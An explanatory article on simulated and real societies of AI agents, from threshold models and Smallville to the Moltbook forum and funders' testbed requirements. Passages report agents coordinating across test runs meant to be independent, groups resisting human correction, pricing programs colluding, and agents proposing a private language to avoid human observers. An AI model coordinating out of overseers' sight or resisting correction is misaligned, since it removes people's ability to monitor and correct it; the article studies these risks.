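# Controlled simulation environments for studying societies of AI agents

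## What is a simulated society of AI agents, and what came before it?

A simulated society of AI agents is a group of AI programs that pursue their own objectives in a shared software world and affect one another over many steps. Researchers set the world's rules, record what happens and study the group as a whole. People and companies now use AI programs to send messages, buy things and edit files, and these programs interact with programs that other people have set up. Testing one such program alone gives little idea of what a thousand of them will do together.

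In this field, an *agent* is a program in which a language model or another learned policy observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. (A policy maps an agent's observations to its next action.) *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the model's prompt, passes its answers to the tools, keeps track of the state of the task and starts the next round. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Two agents running on the same model can have different principals and so work towards opposed ends.

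The *environment* consists of the simulated world's state, the actions it allows, and the rules by which actions change that state. In a simulated market, the state might include every agent's balance and every open offer. A *run* is one complete execution of the simulation from its starting conditions, and the *population* is all the agents that share the environment during a run. *Emergent behaviour* is a pattern across the whole population that arises from interaction and is absent when the same agents act separately. The price that a crowd of traders settles on is emergent. If twenty agents all write politely, their politeness is probably not emergent, because each would write politely alone.

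### Teams, stand-ins for people, and societies

Many systems contain several agents but are not societies. The most common is a team that one party assembles for a single task. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a software project with a planner agent, an executor agent and a reviewer agent. The paper does not count this team as a society because the agents do different jobs but none has its own objective.

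Other researchers use language models as stand-ins for people. They assume that a model trained on human writing has absorbed a wide range of human behaviour and can reproduce it, as *The Energy Society* (2026) explains in its account of earlier simulations. These researchers judge a simulation by how closely the models behave like people. For example, a political scientist who replaces survey respondents with language models would count an answer that no voter would give as an error, but the same answer is data for someone who wants to know how AI agents behave.

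An *agent society* is a population whose members pursue their own objectives, interact repeatedly and are subject to shared rules. Their objectives can be alike, so a hundred agents that each try to enrich themselves would qualify. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* proposes a stricter standard with four properties and concludes that no existing system meets it.

The boundaries are less clean in practice, because each kind of work borrowed methods from the one before it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) traces a progression from task-oriented groups, through a simulated town of a few dozen characters, to Moltbook, a large and persistent online community of agents. Although the town imitated human life, most agent societies built since descend directly from it.

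### Granovetter's two crowds

Studying a society's members one at a time and adding up the results can fail, though it would take much less work than studying them together. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a short demonstration of why. He considered people who must choose between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, and whose choice depends on how many others have already joined. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

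Suppose 100 people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The other 99 have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 99. When the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and the riot grows by one person at a time until it includes all 100.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one deranged troublemaker among them.

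The general rule is brief. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Everything depends on the exact shape of F, about which an average says very little.

An unbroken ladder of thresholds may seem contrived, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve, with 100 people, an average threshold of 25 and a varying spread. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters increases gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that value. He also considered crowds drawn at random. If each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common in a city and 100 residents gather at random, about 51 per cent of gatherings end with one rioter or none, whereas a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold would all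 riot. Two cities with identical populations can therefore have quite different histories by chance alone.

Not every population is so sensitive to small changes. When Granovetter added friendships to the model, so that people gave more weight to those they knew, the crowd with a gap in its thresholds stayed calm and rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. Almost any such change, however, disrupted the riot of 100. The model takes the thresholds as given, but it shows that two populations can be almost identical, member by member, and end up in opposite states. One run of an agent simulation is therefore weak evidence, and knowing the typical agent well may not be enough to predict the outcome.

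### From coins on a board to learning agents

Granovetter had adapted the threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on housing. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) used a random row of 70 stars and zeros to represent residents who each wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of the same kind. Initially, 26 were dissatisfied. They moved in turn, each to the nearest place that met the demand, and after two rounds nobody had a reason to move. The row had become six solid blocks, and 81.5 per cent of neighbours were of the same kind.

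A regular alternation of stars and zeros would have satisfied everyone just as well, so their demand did not require the separation that their moves produced. Schelling got a similar result on a board of 208 squares, a third of them empty, and told readers they could repeat it in ten minutes with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels. The method let a researcher trace a collective pattern, move by move, back to individual choices that nobody would have guessed from the pattern. The model leaves out organised discrimination and income differences, and Schelling acknowledged that both might matter more than his own subject in terms of civil rights and social equity.

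Computers made it possible to simulate demography, conflict and trade together in one population. In Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell (1996) describe in *Growing Artificial Societies*, simulated people live on a landscape of sugar. They differ in vision and metabolism, but all follow the same movement rule. Each looks as far as it can, goes to the spot with the most sugar and eats it. Moving burns sugar, and those who run out die. Epstein and Axtell then added features step by step. When they added seasons, the simulated people migrated. When they added reproduction and the spread of cultural traits, two "tribes" formed around two sugar peaks and later fought in the lowlands between them. When they added a second good, spice, and allowed trade, a market formed.

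Epstein (1999) argues in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* that explaining how a social pattern emerges requires growing it in a simulation. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He adds that a set of rules that produces the pattern is only a candidate explanation, since other rules may produce it equally well. A simulation that fails to reproduce a pattern can be more informative. Epstein reports a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in Arizona until they disappeared from it around 1300. Rules based only on the natural environment reproduced a steep fall in population around that date but left some households in the valley, which suggests that something besides the food supply drove the last of them out.

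In all these models a person wrote the agents' behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the programmer specifies only a reward, and training adjusts the agents' behaviour to earn more of it. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a persistent world modelled on online role-playing games, with up to 128 agents at once. An agent earned one point for each time step it stayed alive. Food ran out and grew back slowly, and agents could attack one another. When the researchers merged populations that had trained at different sizes, agents from the larger populations always did better. Groups with separate neural networks also settled in different parts of the map, though no one had rewarded them for doing so.

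But agents that train together can learn to deal well only with one another. To test for this problem, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a *testbed*, an environment kept fixed so that different agents, rules or methods can be compared in it. Each test combines a familiar "substrate" (the map, the objects and the physics) with a "background population" of agents that the tested agents have never met. In one substrate, players eat berries for reward, but the berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and cleaning it takes time away from eating. Across more than 80 tests with two to sixteen players, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

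Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 250 tests in *Melting Pot 2.0*. They liked to think of training in it as a chance for agents to form an "artificial civil society" with its own norms and institutions. The agents did not talk to each other, though, because the original suite had left out language and communication.

### Twenty-five agents in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced conversation to simulated societies. The researchers placed 25 characters in Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game The Sims, and gave each a one-paragraph biography. A version of ChatGPT generated what the characters did and said. The model could not process a character's whole history at once, so the researchers built a system around it to handle memory, reflection and planning.

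Memory is a growing list of sentences in plain English, one for each thing the agent has observed. When the agent has to act, the program scores every entry:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. The model rates each event's importance from 1 to 10 (cleaning a room got a 2, and asking out a crush got an 8). Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt.

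Reflection turns observations into general conclusions. It happens two or three times a game day, once enough important things have happened. The program shows the model the latest 100 entries, asks which questions they raise, and has it draw conclusions that cite entries as evidence. These conclusions are then stored in memory with everything else. When the researchers asked the student Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he only passed in the corridor, but with reflection he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

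Planning keeps behaviour coherent over a day. Without planning, a model that picked a sensible action for each moment had the agent Klaus eating lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The full system drafts the day in five to eight blocks, splits them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises the plan when something happens.

The researchers told one agent, Isabella, that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. After two game days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited came. The number of agents who knew that another agent was running for mayor rose from one to eight. Park and colleagues checked the memory records to make sure that the agents had not made up this knowledge. In a separate test, 100 human judges found the full system's interview answers more believable than answers from versions with parts removed.

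That is good evidence that the design achieves believability, which was the project's goal, but weaker evidence about how populations behave. The party figures come from a single simulation of two game days, which took several days to compute and cost thousands of dollars. A second run would be useful because, as with Granovetter's crowds, the outcome might be different.

### What changed when language models replaced hand-written rules

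Characters in older games could do only what someone had scripted, so a designer would have had to script dozens of them to stage a party. In Smallville, a designer could do this by giving one agent a single sentence. The agents could say anything, so they could invite, decline, gossip and campaign without anyone having to list these actions beforehand.

The agents also knew things that no one in the town had told them. They needed no instructions on what a Valentine's party involves. One described her neighbour, who was named Adam Smith, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Others entered a one-person bathroom in the college dormitory while it was occupied, apparently because they assumed it held several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. An experimenter can set the starting conditions of such a world, but cannot start the agents without prior knowledge.

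This makes explanation harder. Sugarscape's movement rule fits in a sentence, and anyone can check a move against it. Epstein's test, whether a given set of rules produces the pattern, assumes that the researcher can write the rules down. With language-model agents, a large part of the "rules" is the model, and the people who run the simulation often played no part in training it. Park and colleagues met this problem when their agents were too agreeable. Isabella received many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely said no. Over time, she began telling people that she was very interested in literature. The researchers suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. All 25 agents ran on the same model, so a habit from its training would appear throughout Smallville,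 and an observer could easily mistake it for a custom of the town.

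## Why have agent societies so far arisen by accident?

In Smallville, researchers could look up what each resident remembered. Nobody had that kind of access to Moltbook, the best-known agent society since. It is an online forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people, in principle, only watch. Its founder was building a product, so researchers had to work out later what had happened there, mostly from public posts.

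### The launch of Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, whose company sells AI shopping assistants, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He bought a new computer, installed OpenClaw and named the resulting agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. OpenClaw is a free program that lets anyone run a language model as a personal agent around the clock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* that Schlicht wanted to give the agent a purpose beyond to-do lists and email. He described a forum like Reddit to the agent, and it wrote the software in a day or two.

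More than 10,000 agents joined Moltbook in two days. After five days the site claimed 1.5 million agents, with over 124,000 posts in nearly 15,000 sub-forums. One agent founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and built a website for it. Another complained that humans were taking screenshots, and others proposed a private language in response. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who saw the "very early stages of the singularity", and also notes that some people seemed to be posing as agents. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called events on the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but the screenshots he was sharing turned out to be fake.

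On 31 January the security company Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to anyone. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz found the database key within minutes by browsing the site as an ordinary visitor. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. A person could register millions of agents with a simple loop, or post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw, a stranger could also take over any account or rewrite any post. The membership figure is therefore nearly worthless as a measure of the population, and nobody can be sure who wrote a given post from the first days.

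Despite this, Meta agreed on 10 March to acquire the site, less than six weeks after its launch, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

### Who was posting?

An agent on Moltbook wakes on a timer, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. It reads the forum, decides whether to write something and goes dormant again. Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who told it to post would break the rhythm. For each agent he calculated the coefficient of variation:

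CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours scores 1.6. Li treated agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced, and left the cases in between undecided.

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 of these agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for the analysis. Of those, 15.3 per cent posted regularly and 54.8 per cent irregularly. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines to the first agent to post about each. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular posters, and none of the six themes began with a clearly regular one. Li concludes that the sensational stories were overwhelmingly the work of people.

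The timing evidence only weakly supports that conclusion. An agent can post irregularly without being prompted, because it decides at each visit whether to post. If it posts at random on a share p of its visits, its score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on a quarter of its visits therefore scores 0.87, which falls in the undecided range, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to score below 0.5. Conversely, Li acknowledges that a person who runs a script on a timer looks autonomous. The headline themes are also too few to prove much. Li could classify the first poster for only four of them, and if regular agents are 15 per cent of the total, four posters picked at random would include no regular agents about half the time.

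The supporting evidence also did not hold up as the data grew. In Li's first version, dated 7 February, irregular posters were more likely to belong to owners with no followers on X and to write promotional posts. The longer version finds no meaningful link between timing and either content or ownership, and relies mainly on an outage. When Moltbook came back online on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that irregular posters returned first and made up 87.7 per cent of those active in the first six hours, but elsewhere in the paper he writes that agents on timers resumed before their owners did. His start and end dates for the outage are 68 hours apart, but he gives its length as 44 hours. His start date also places the beginning of the outage four hours before Wiz first contacted Moltbook. A start one day later would fix both problems.

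Other evidence does point to heavy human involvement. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can post at any hour and some owners may have switched their computers off at night. Li found that four accounts, posting within seconds of one another, wrote 32 per cent of the comments in his first sample, nearly all of them on a single day. But language models probably did write much of the text. When the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent, it wrote posts much like the rest. Platformer adds that Claude, the model behind many Moltbook agents, tends to drift into discussing consciousness when it talks to copies of itself. So an owner may have started a theme that the models were already inclined to take up, and the timing of posts can't show how much each contributed.

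### Many posts, few conversations

Zhang and colleagues studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. They counted 148,273 pairs in which one agent had replied to the other, and replies went both ways in only 4.1 per cent of them. Of 345,580 comments, 88.8 per cent replied to a post rather than to another comment. No thread went more than four levels deep, whereas threads on Reddit often go deeper than ten. Li, using different data and a different counting method, put reciprocity at 1.09 per cent, against 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks.

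Half of all posts drew a first comment within 16 seconds. Replies can come this quickly even when no agent is waiting for new posts. If 10,000 agents each checked the site every four hours, one would arrive about every one and a half seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the agents developed governance, an economy and religion within three to five days. Their evidence for this is mostly keyword counts, such as 99,952 mentions of governance themes. Models trained on human writing can discuss government at length without forming one, and the researchers leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or repeating patterns from their training. Nearly half of the sub-forums became inactive within an hour of being created.

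In aggregate, however, the activity looks much more human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed a larger collection of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. As in human communities, a few members did a large share of the posting, a few posts drew most of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time. One difference was that discussion and upvotes did not grow together the way they do among people. These findings are compatible with the low reciprocity, because attention can be distributed across a forum as it is among humans even if few pairs of members ever talk to each other.

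*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed the agents. Li, Li and Zhou define AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any effect of outside causes or drift that would happen anyway. They looked for it in the whole forum, in individual agents and in the pattern of influence.

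For the forum as a whole, they turned each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places texts of similar meaning close together. They then averaged each day's posts:

c(t) = (1 / N) Σ v(p)

Here v(p) is the embedding of post p, and N is the number of posts on day t. After the first burst of growth, the daily averages were almost identical, but individual posts remained unlike one another, so the forum had not become an echo chamber. New phrases kept appearing and old ones kept dropping out at a steady rate.

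If each agent wrote from its own instructions and never read the others' posts, the daily average would still settle and the posts would still vary. The test on single agents is therefore more important. In that test, Li, Li and Zhou found "interaction without influence". Agents did not adjust to the feedback their posts received or to the agents they dealt with. No lasting leaders appeared, and the agents had no shared memory of who was influential.

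The paper assumes that no humans take part in the interaction, which is hard to reconcile with what Wiz found. If owners were supplying topics, an agent that ignored its neighbours may have been obeying its owner. The result still shows that millions of interactions did not make the agents on Moltbook alike, but it is weaker evidence about whether language models can be socialised at all.

### What nobody controlled

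Observers can easily mistake behaviour prompted by a platform for a custom the agents developed themselves. The phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the outage and looked like an affectionate custom. Li found its source in Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today".

Every agent on the site runs on such files. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the platform's files determine what agents do, how often they act and what limits apply, and editing these files changes how agents behave over time. Owners also add their own files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the typical Moltbook agent as closer to a "programmable persona" than to an independent actor, so a manipulative post may only reflect an owner's instructions.

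The model, the owner's file, the platform's file and the other agents all varied at once, so the records leave some basic questions open. Threads may have been shallow because language models are poor at keeping up a conversation, or because a visitor who returns four hours later finds a new page of posts. Changing only the interval between visits would help to separate these explanations, but nobody tried it. We also can't tell whether Crustafarianism would have appeared without a person's help. As *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* points out, public traces do not show what objectives the owners had set, or whether an agent or its owner chose a given action. There was also only one Moltbook, and a second forum opened a week later to much the same agents might have turned out quite differently, as with Granovetter's crowds.

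### Four explanations

Schlicht wanted agents to meet, but the agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation were meant to work separately. They formed an organised group of about 1,200, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses this case and two others. In one, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated across test runs that were supposed to be independent. In the other, a hacking group divided a spying campaign among Claude agents. The two test cases were accidents, but the hackers planned their group of agents and gave it a single aim, which makes it a team.

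One explanation is that developers test models one at a time. A new model usually comes with a system card, in which its developer reports what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anderson, writing in late August 2026, knew of only two exceptions in system cards: some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses. He considers this a serious gap because a group can lack the safety properties of its members. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept human correction can resist it as a group. He allows that a single-agent test might still reveal a bad tendency, but not how a large group would develop.

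This explains why agent societies surprise developers better than it explains why they form. Moltbook would have opened on the same day even if every system card had included a chapter on groups of agents. Anderson's point about training is more relevant to why they form. AI companies already train agents to work under the direction of other agents, and he expects more complex group training as tasks get larger. An agent that has learned to defer to its teammates may also defer to agents it was never supposed to work with.

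Another explanation is that no one is in charge of interactions between agents with different principals. On Moltbook, one company had trained the model, open-source programmers had written the harness, an owner had written the personality file and Schlicht had set up the forum. Each was responsible for only one part. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* describes a purer hypothetical case, in which agents across the open internet serve their own users and deal with one another through improvised channels, with no common rules and no way to resolve disputes. The paper argues that such agents would not form a society. Its argument rests on a definition rather than data, but it identifies the rules and dispute resolution that are missing when no one is in charge.

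Moltbook only partly fits this explanation, because it had an owner who could intervene and who reset every agent's login. Li also reports that the four busiest accounts' share of comments fell from 32 per cent to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened. Moltbook could therefore be governed, but the governing started late. The lack of an owner matters more where agents meet by email or through a string of web services, since no single operator sees the whole exchange.

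Shared infrastructure can also connect agents without anyone intending it. In the Mythos 5 case, the runs were separate, but agents in all of them could reach the same public websites. On Moltbook, agents had sent one another working keys to OpenAI accounts in private messages, so a fault in the forum's database exposed accounts at an unrelated company. Anderson expects larger effects where many copies of a model work in the same place, such as an AI company's codebase. Some feature of that place might make one copy misbehave, and it would probably affect the others too. This is a forecast, and agents that fail together need not be a society, since they may never interact. Still, of the four explanations, shared infrastructure best accounts for groups of agents that nobody meant to connect.

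The last explanation is that companies can release products faster than researchers can run experiments. Li's first version, an early attempt to measure who was really posting, is dated ten days after the launch. By then, Moltbook had been claiming 1.5 million agents for several days. Even Smallville's two game days had taken longer than that to compute. Developers also have a commercial reason to connect agents first and study them later. In a statement on the purchase, quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*, Meta praised the founders' approach to "connecting agents through an always-on directory".

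Lack of time is a poor excuse for some of what went wrong, though. Wiz found the open database within minutes, so an afternoon of testing would have been enough to catch it. The founder could also have learned from earlier experiments. Platformer names Smallville and Act I, a 2024 project in which language-model bots talked with people and with each other, and judges that Moltbook largely repeated what researchers had already seen. But nothing obliged the founder of a forum to look for this earlier work.

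### Planned or unplanned, open or closed

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, draws two distinctions that make the word "accident" more precise. An agent economy is *intentional* if someone designs it for a purpose, and *emergent* if it grows out of many separate decisions to put agents to work. (Emergent behaviour is different, since it can appear even in a society that someone planned in every detail.) An agent economy is also *permeable* if money, information and harm can move both ways between it and the human economy, and *impermeable* if they cannot.

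Tomašev and colleagues call all of these "sandbox economies", even the permeable ones, although a sandbox usually means an environment cut off from real systems. They expect current trends to produce an agent economy that is both emergent and highly permeable, and would prefer people to choose both features deliberately while they still can.

Smallville was intentional and closed, so a failure such as a poorly attended party stayed inside the simulation. Moltbook was permeable from the start, since account keys, cryptocurrency promotions and malicious instructions could pass between the forum and the outside world. It is harder to classify as intentional or accidental. Schlicht intended a forum with posts, votes and sub-forums, but he did not choose its members or their objectives, and there is no sign that he planned for a religion or for accounts that posted comments by the thousand. Whether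 a society is intentional and whether it is closed are therefore both matters of degree, and they vary independently. AI Village, for example, is intentional and permeable, because its organisers deliberately put a small group of agents to work on the open internet.

Some agent societies were designed deliberately, so the claim that they arise by accident is false as a general statement. Researchers designed Smallville and *Neural MMO*, and Emergence World is also a purpose-built simulation. Li, Li and Zhou also list Project Sid, with about 1,000 agents, and Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents that ran for months with about 65,000. But the agent societies with real users and real consequences were mostly not designed as societies. People built a forum or a test, and the agents' interactions became important before anyone had decided what rules should govern them or how to tell whether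 the rules worked.

Financial exchanges are the best counterexample. Large numbers of programs trade there with real money, under strict rules that people wrote for the purpose. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* excludes exchanges because the programs carry out fixed strategies, so any society there is one of firms. If the firms handed their trading to agents that devised their own strategies, this reason would no longer apply, and the exchange would be a permeable agent society with designed institutions from the start.

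The claim that agent societies have mostly arisen by accident also rests on a handful of public cases, and accidents are more likely than successes to become public. If a company runs a well-governed market for agents on its own servers, security researchers have nothing to expose and journalists have little to report.

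## What must an environment contain for a society to form in it?

A simulation's environment limits which behaviours it can produce. For example, if all the agents know the same things, lying is pointless, and the experimenter will learn nothing about lying however many agents take part.

One way to decide what an environment must contain is to start from a definition of a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, by Geon Lee and colleagues, proposes four properties that a population needs to be a society: individualised objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale and complexity. It describes all four as necessary but does not claim the list is complete. Another way is to start from the things that could go wrong in a group of agents and work out what each would require to occur.

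### Four properties

An agent has an *individualised objective* if it pursues its own interests, or its user's, regardless of the system's overall purpose. It must be able to do so even when this puts it in conflict with other agents or the platform. A trader in a market qualifies because it can ignore or undermine the market's purpose, while a reviewer agent on a software team does not. Excluding such teams is convincing, but Lee and colleagues also exclude Smallville, whose residents they describe as sharing cooperative goals. That exclusion is doubtful, because no common purpose required one resident to run for mayor or another to hold a party. The residents were agreeable, but agents can get along while pursuing different objectives.

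*Rules and governance* cover what agents may do, what they can see, how disputes end and what happens to those who break the rules. Requiring them excludes agents that share only a connection over the open internet, but this exclusion is less convincing. Any simulation has the first two kinds of rule, because its program must specify which actions exist and what each agent observes. Dispute settlement and penalties are optional, and a researcher may want to see whether agents develop them unaided. If a population must have them to count as a society, nobody can study how a society acquires them. It makes more sense to treat governance as a variable that can be set to zero.

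*Autonomy* means that the agents themselves make most of the decisions, though a user may give them a general goal. This requirement excludes financial exchanges, where Lee and colleagues attribute any collective pattern to human design choices. But Schelling's pennies and nickels had no autonomy either, and they produced a segregated board that nobody designed. It is also hard to decide which programs lack autonomy, because some pricing programs already adapt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of German petrol stations that adopted such programs from 2017. In local markets with two competitors, profit margins rose by 28 per cent, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. The exclusion works for programs with fixed strategies, but not for all the software that trades today.

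The *scale and complexity* criterion requires a large population whose members interact over a long period and produce collective patterns that cannot be reduced to individual behaviour. It rightly excludes a commercial chatbot with billions of conversations, because the chatbot's copies form no lasting relationships and do not influence one another. It also excludes three agents haggling over a price. That exclusion is harder to judge because Lee and colleagues give no minimum number, although they consider Smallville's 25 residents too few.

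A more serious problem is that this definition counts a population as a society only if irreducible patterns appear. An experimenter therefore cannot tell whether a population was a society until the run is over, and agent societies show emergent behaviour by definition. The definition would be more useful if it specified only numbers and duration and left experimenters to look for the patterns.

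Existing systems fall short in different ways. AgentSociety has enough agents, with 10,000, but Lee and colleagues find that its agents have cooperative objectives and live under rules that the designers fixed. Economic simulations give agents competing profit motives but often contain only two agents.

Combining the properties is difficult because they interfere with one another. Strict rules leave little room for autonomy, while very loose ones may leave agents with no reason to deal with each other. Lee and colleagues therefore want to express each property as quantities that can be adjusted. Autonomy, for instance, could be the number of actions open to an agent, or how rarely the platform audits it. Adding agents can also make a working rule fail. A turn-taking protocol that suits a few agents may break down when hundreds send messages at once to get in first, and the researcher may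 then mistake the protocol's failure for a finding about societies.

### What the funders asked for

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research funder, are joint funders, with support from Google.org. The first of the call's four research areas is sandboxes and testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations.

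The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* describes the lack of realistic, reproducible testbeds as the bottleneck for experiments on agents with different principals. It makes five demands of a new environment:

- **Scalable:** it can hold a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- **High-fidelity:** it captures how agents built on the most advanced models behave, without reducing them to coarse abstractions.
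- **Externally valid:** researchers can say under which real conditions its results deserve trust and under which they do not.
- **Safe and secure:** dangerous group behaviour can occur in it without escaping.
- **Reproducible:** different researchers can use it to compare methods.

The call notes that scale and fidelity conflict, and suggests that smaller models might stand in for the most advanced ones. It does not discuss other conflicts, such as the one between fidelity and safety. Deployed agents browse the live web and spend real money, and an environment that lets them do so is no longer a sandbox. A sealed copy of the web is safer, but it lacks the strangers an agent would meet on the real one.

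Fidelity also conflicts with reproducibility. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a testbed that was realistic in June may be out of date by December. If a company then withdraws the old model, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Large simulations are also expensive to repeat. If cost rises in proportion to the number of agents, one run with 10,000 agents costs as much as a hundred runs with 100. Granovetter's model of crowds is a good reason to prefer the hundred runs, because it shows that nearly identical groups can behave very differently.

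The call defines external validity as knowledge of a simulation's limits, which is different from fidelity. A crude simulated market would meet this requirement if researchers knew which real markets it resembled and in what respects. Realism would not be enough if nobody knew when to trust the results. Safety and reproducibility support each other, because a closed world is both safer and easier to restart from the same state.

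Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders expected to announce awards in the autumn. No awards were public by late October, and the newest post on the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog at that time was from 9 September.

### From risks to ingredients

The five demands describe the qualities of a good environment but cover little of its contents. The taxonomy in Hammond and colleagues' report is more useful for that. It distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail from seven risk factors that can lead to failure. Although the report is a catalogue of dangers, a builder can work back from these dangers to a list of what the environment should contain.

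*Miscoordination* is the failure of agents with the same goal to achieve it. It requires an environment with at least two workable conventions that clash and some limit on communication, since agents that share a goal and have time to talk can agree on a convention. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal, so requiring each agent to have its own objective would exclude the purest cases of miscoordination.

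The report defines *conflict* broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one agent could have done better without making any other worse off. Conflict generally requires scarcity. In the report's example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In a simulated town with unlimited tables, this would harm nobody, and the experimenter would have no reason to notice it.

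*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, so the environment must contain someone it harms. Two sellers who keep their prices high are colluding only if the environment also has customers. The harmed party might also be an overseer, if the agents' task is to check one another's work.

The risk factors require further features of the environment. *Information asymmetries* require private information, such as a seller's knowledge of a car's faults. *Network effects* require that some agents can reach others only through intermediaries. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round whether it could still answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. These errors would not have accumulated if every reader had access to the original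 article.

*Destabilising dynamics* arise when agents keep adjusting to one another, so agents need some memory of what others did and repeated chances to respond. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. This could not have happened if each program had set its price only once. Speed also matters, because a simulation that pauses after every move for a supervisor to check gives people time they would not have in a real crash. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

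*Selection pressures* require that agents be replaced. Users and developers drop agents that do badly and copy those that do well, so the traits of successful agents spread. Without replacement, a ruthless agent may get rich, but it will not be copied. The environment therefore needs a rule for removing and copying agents, and its builder has to choose what counts as success. For example, judging agents by how far they outdo others may favour those that harm their rivals.

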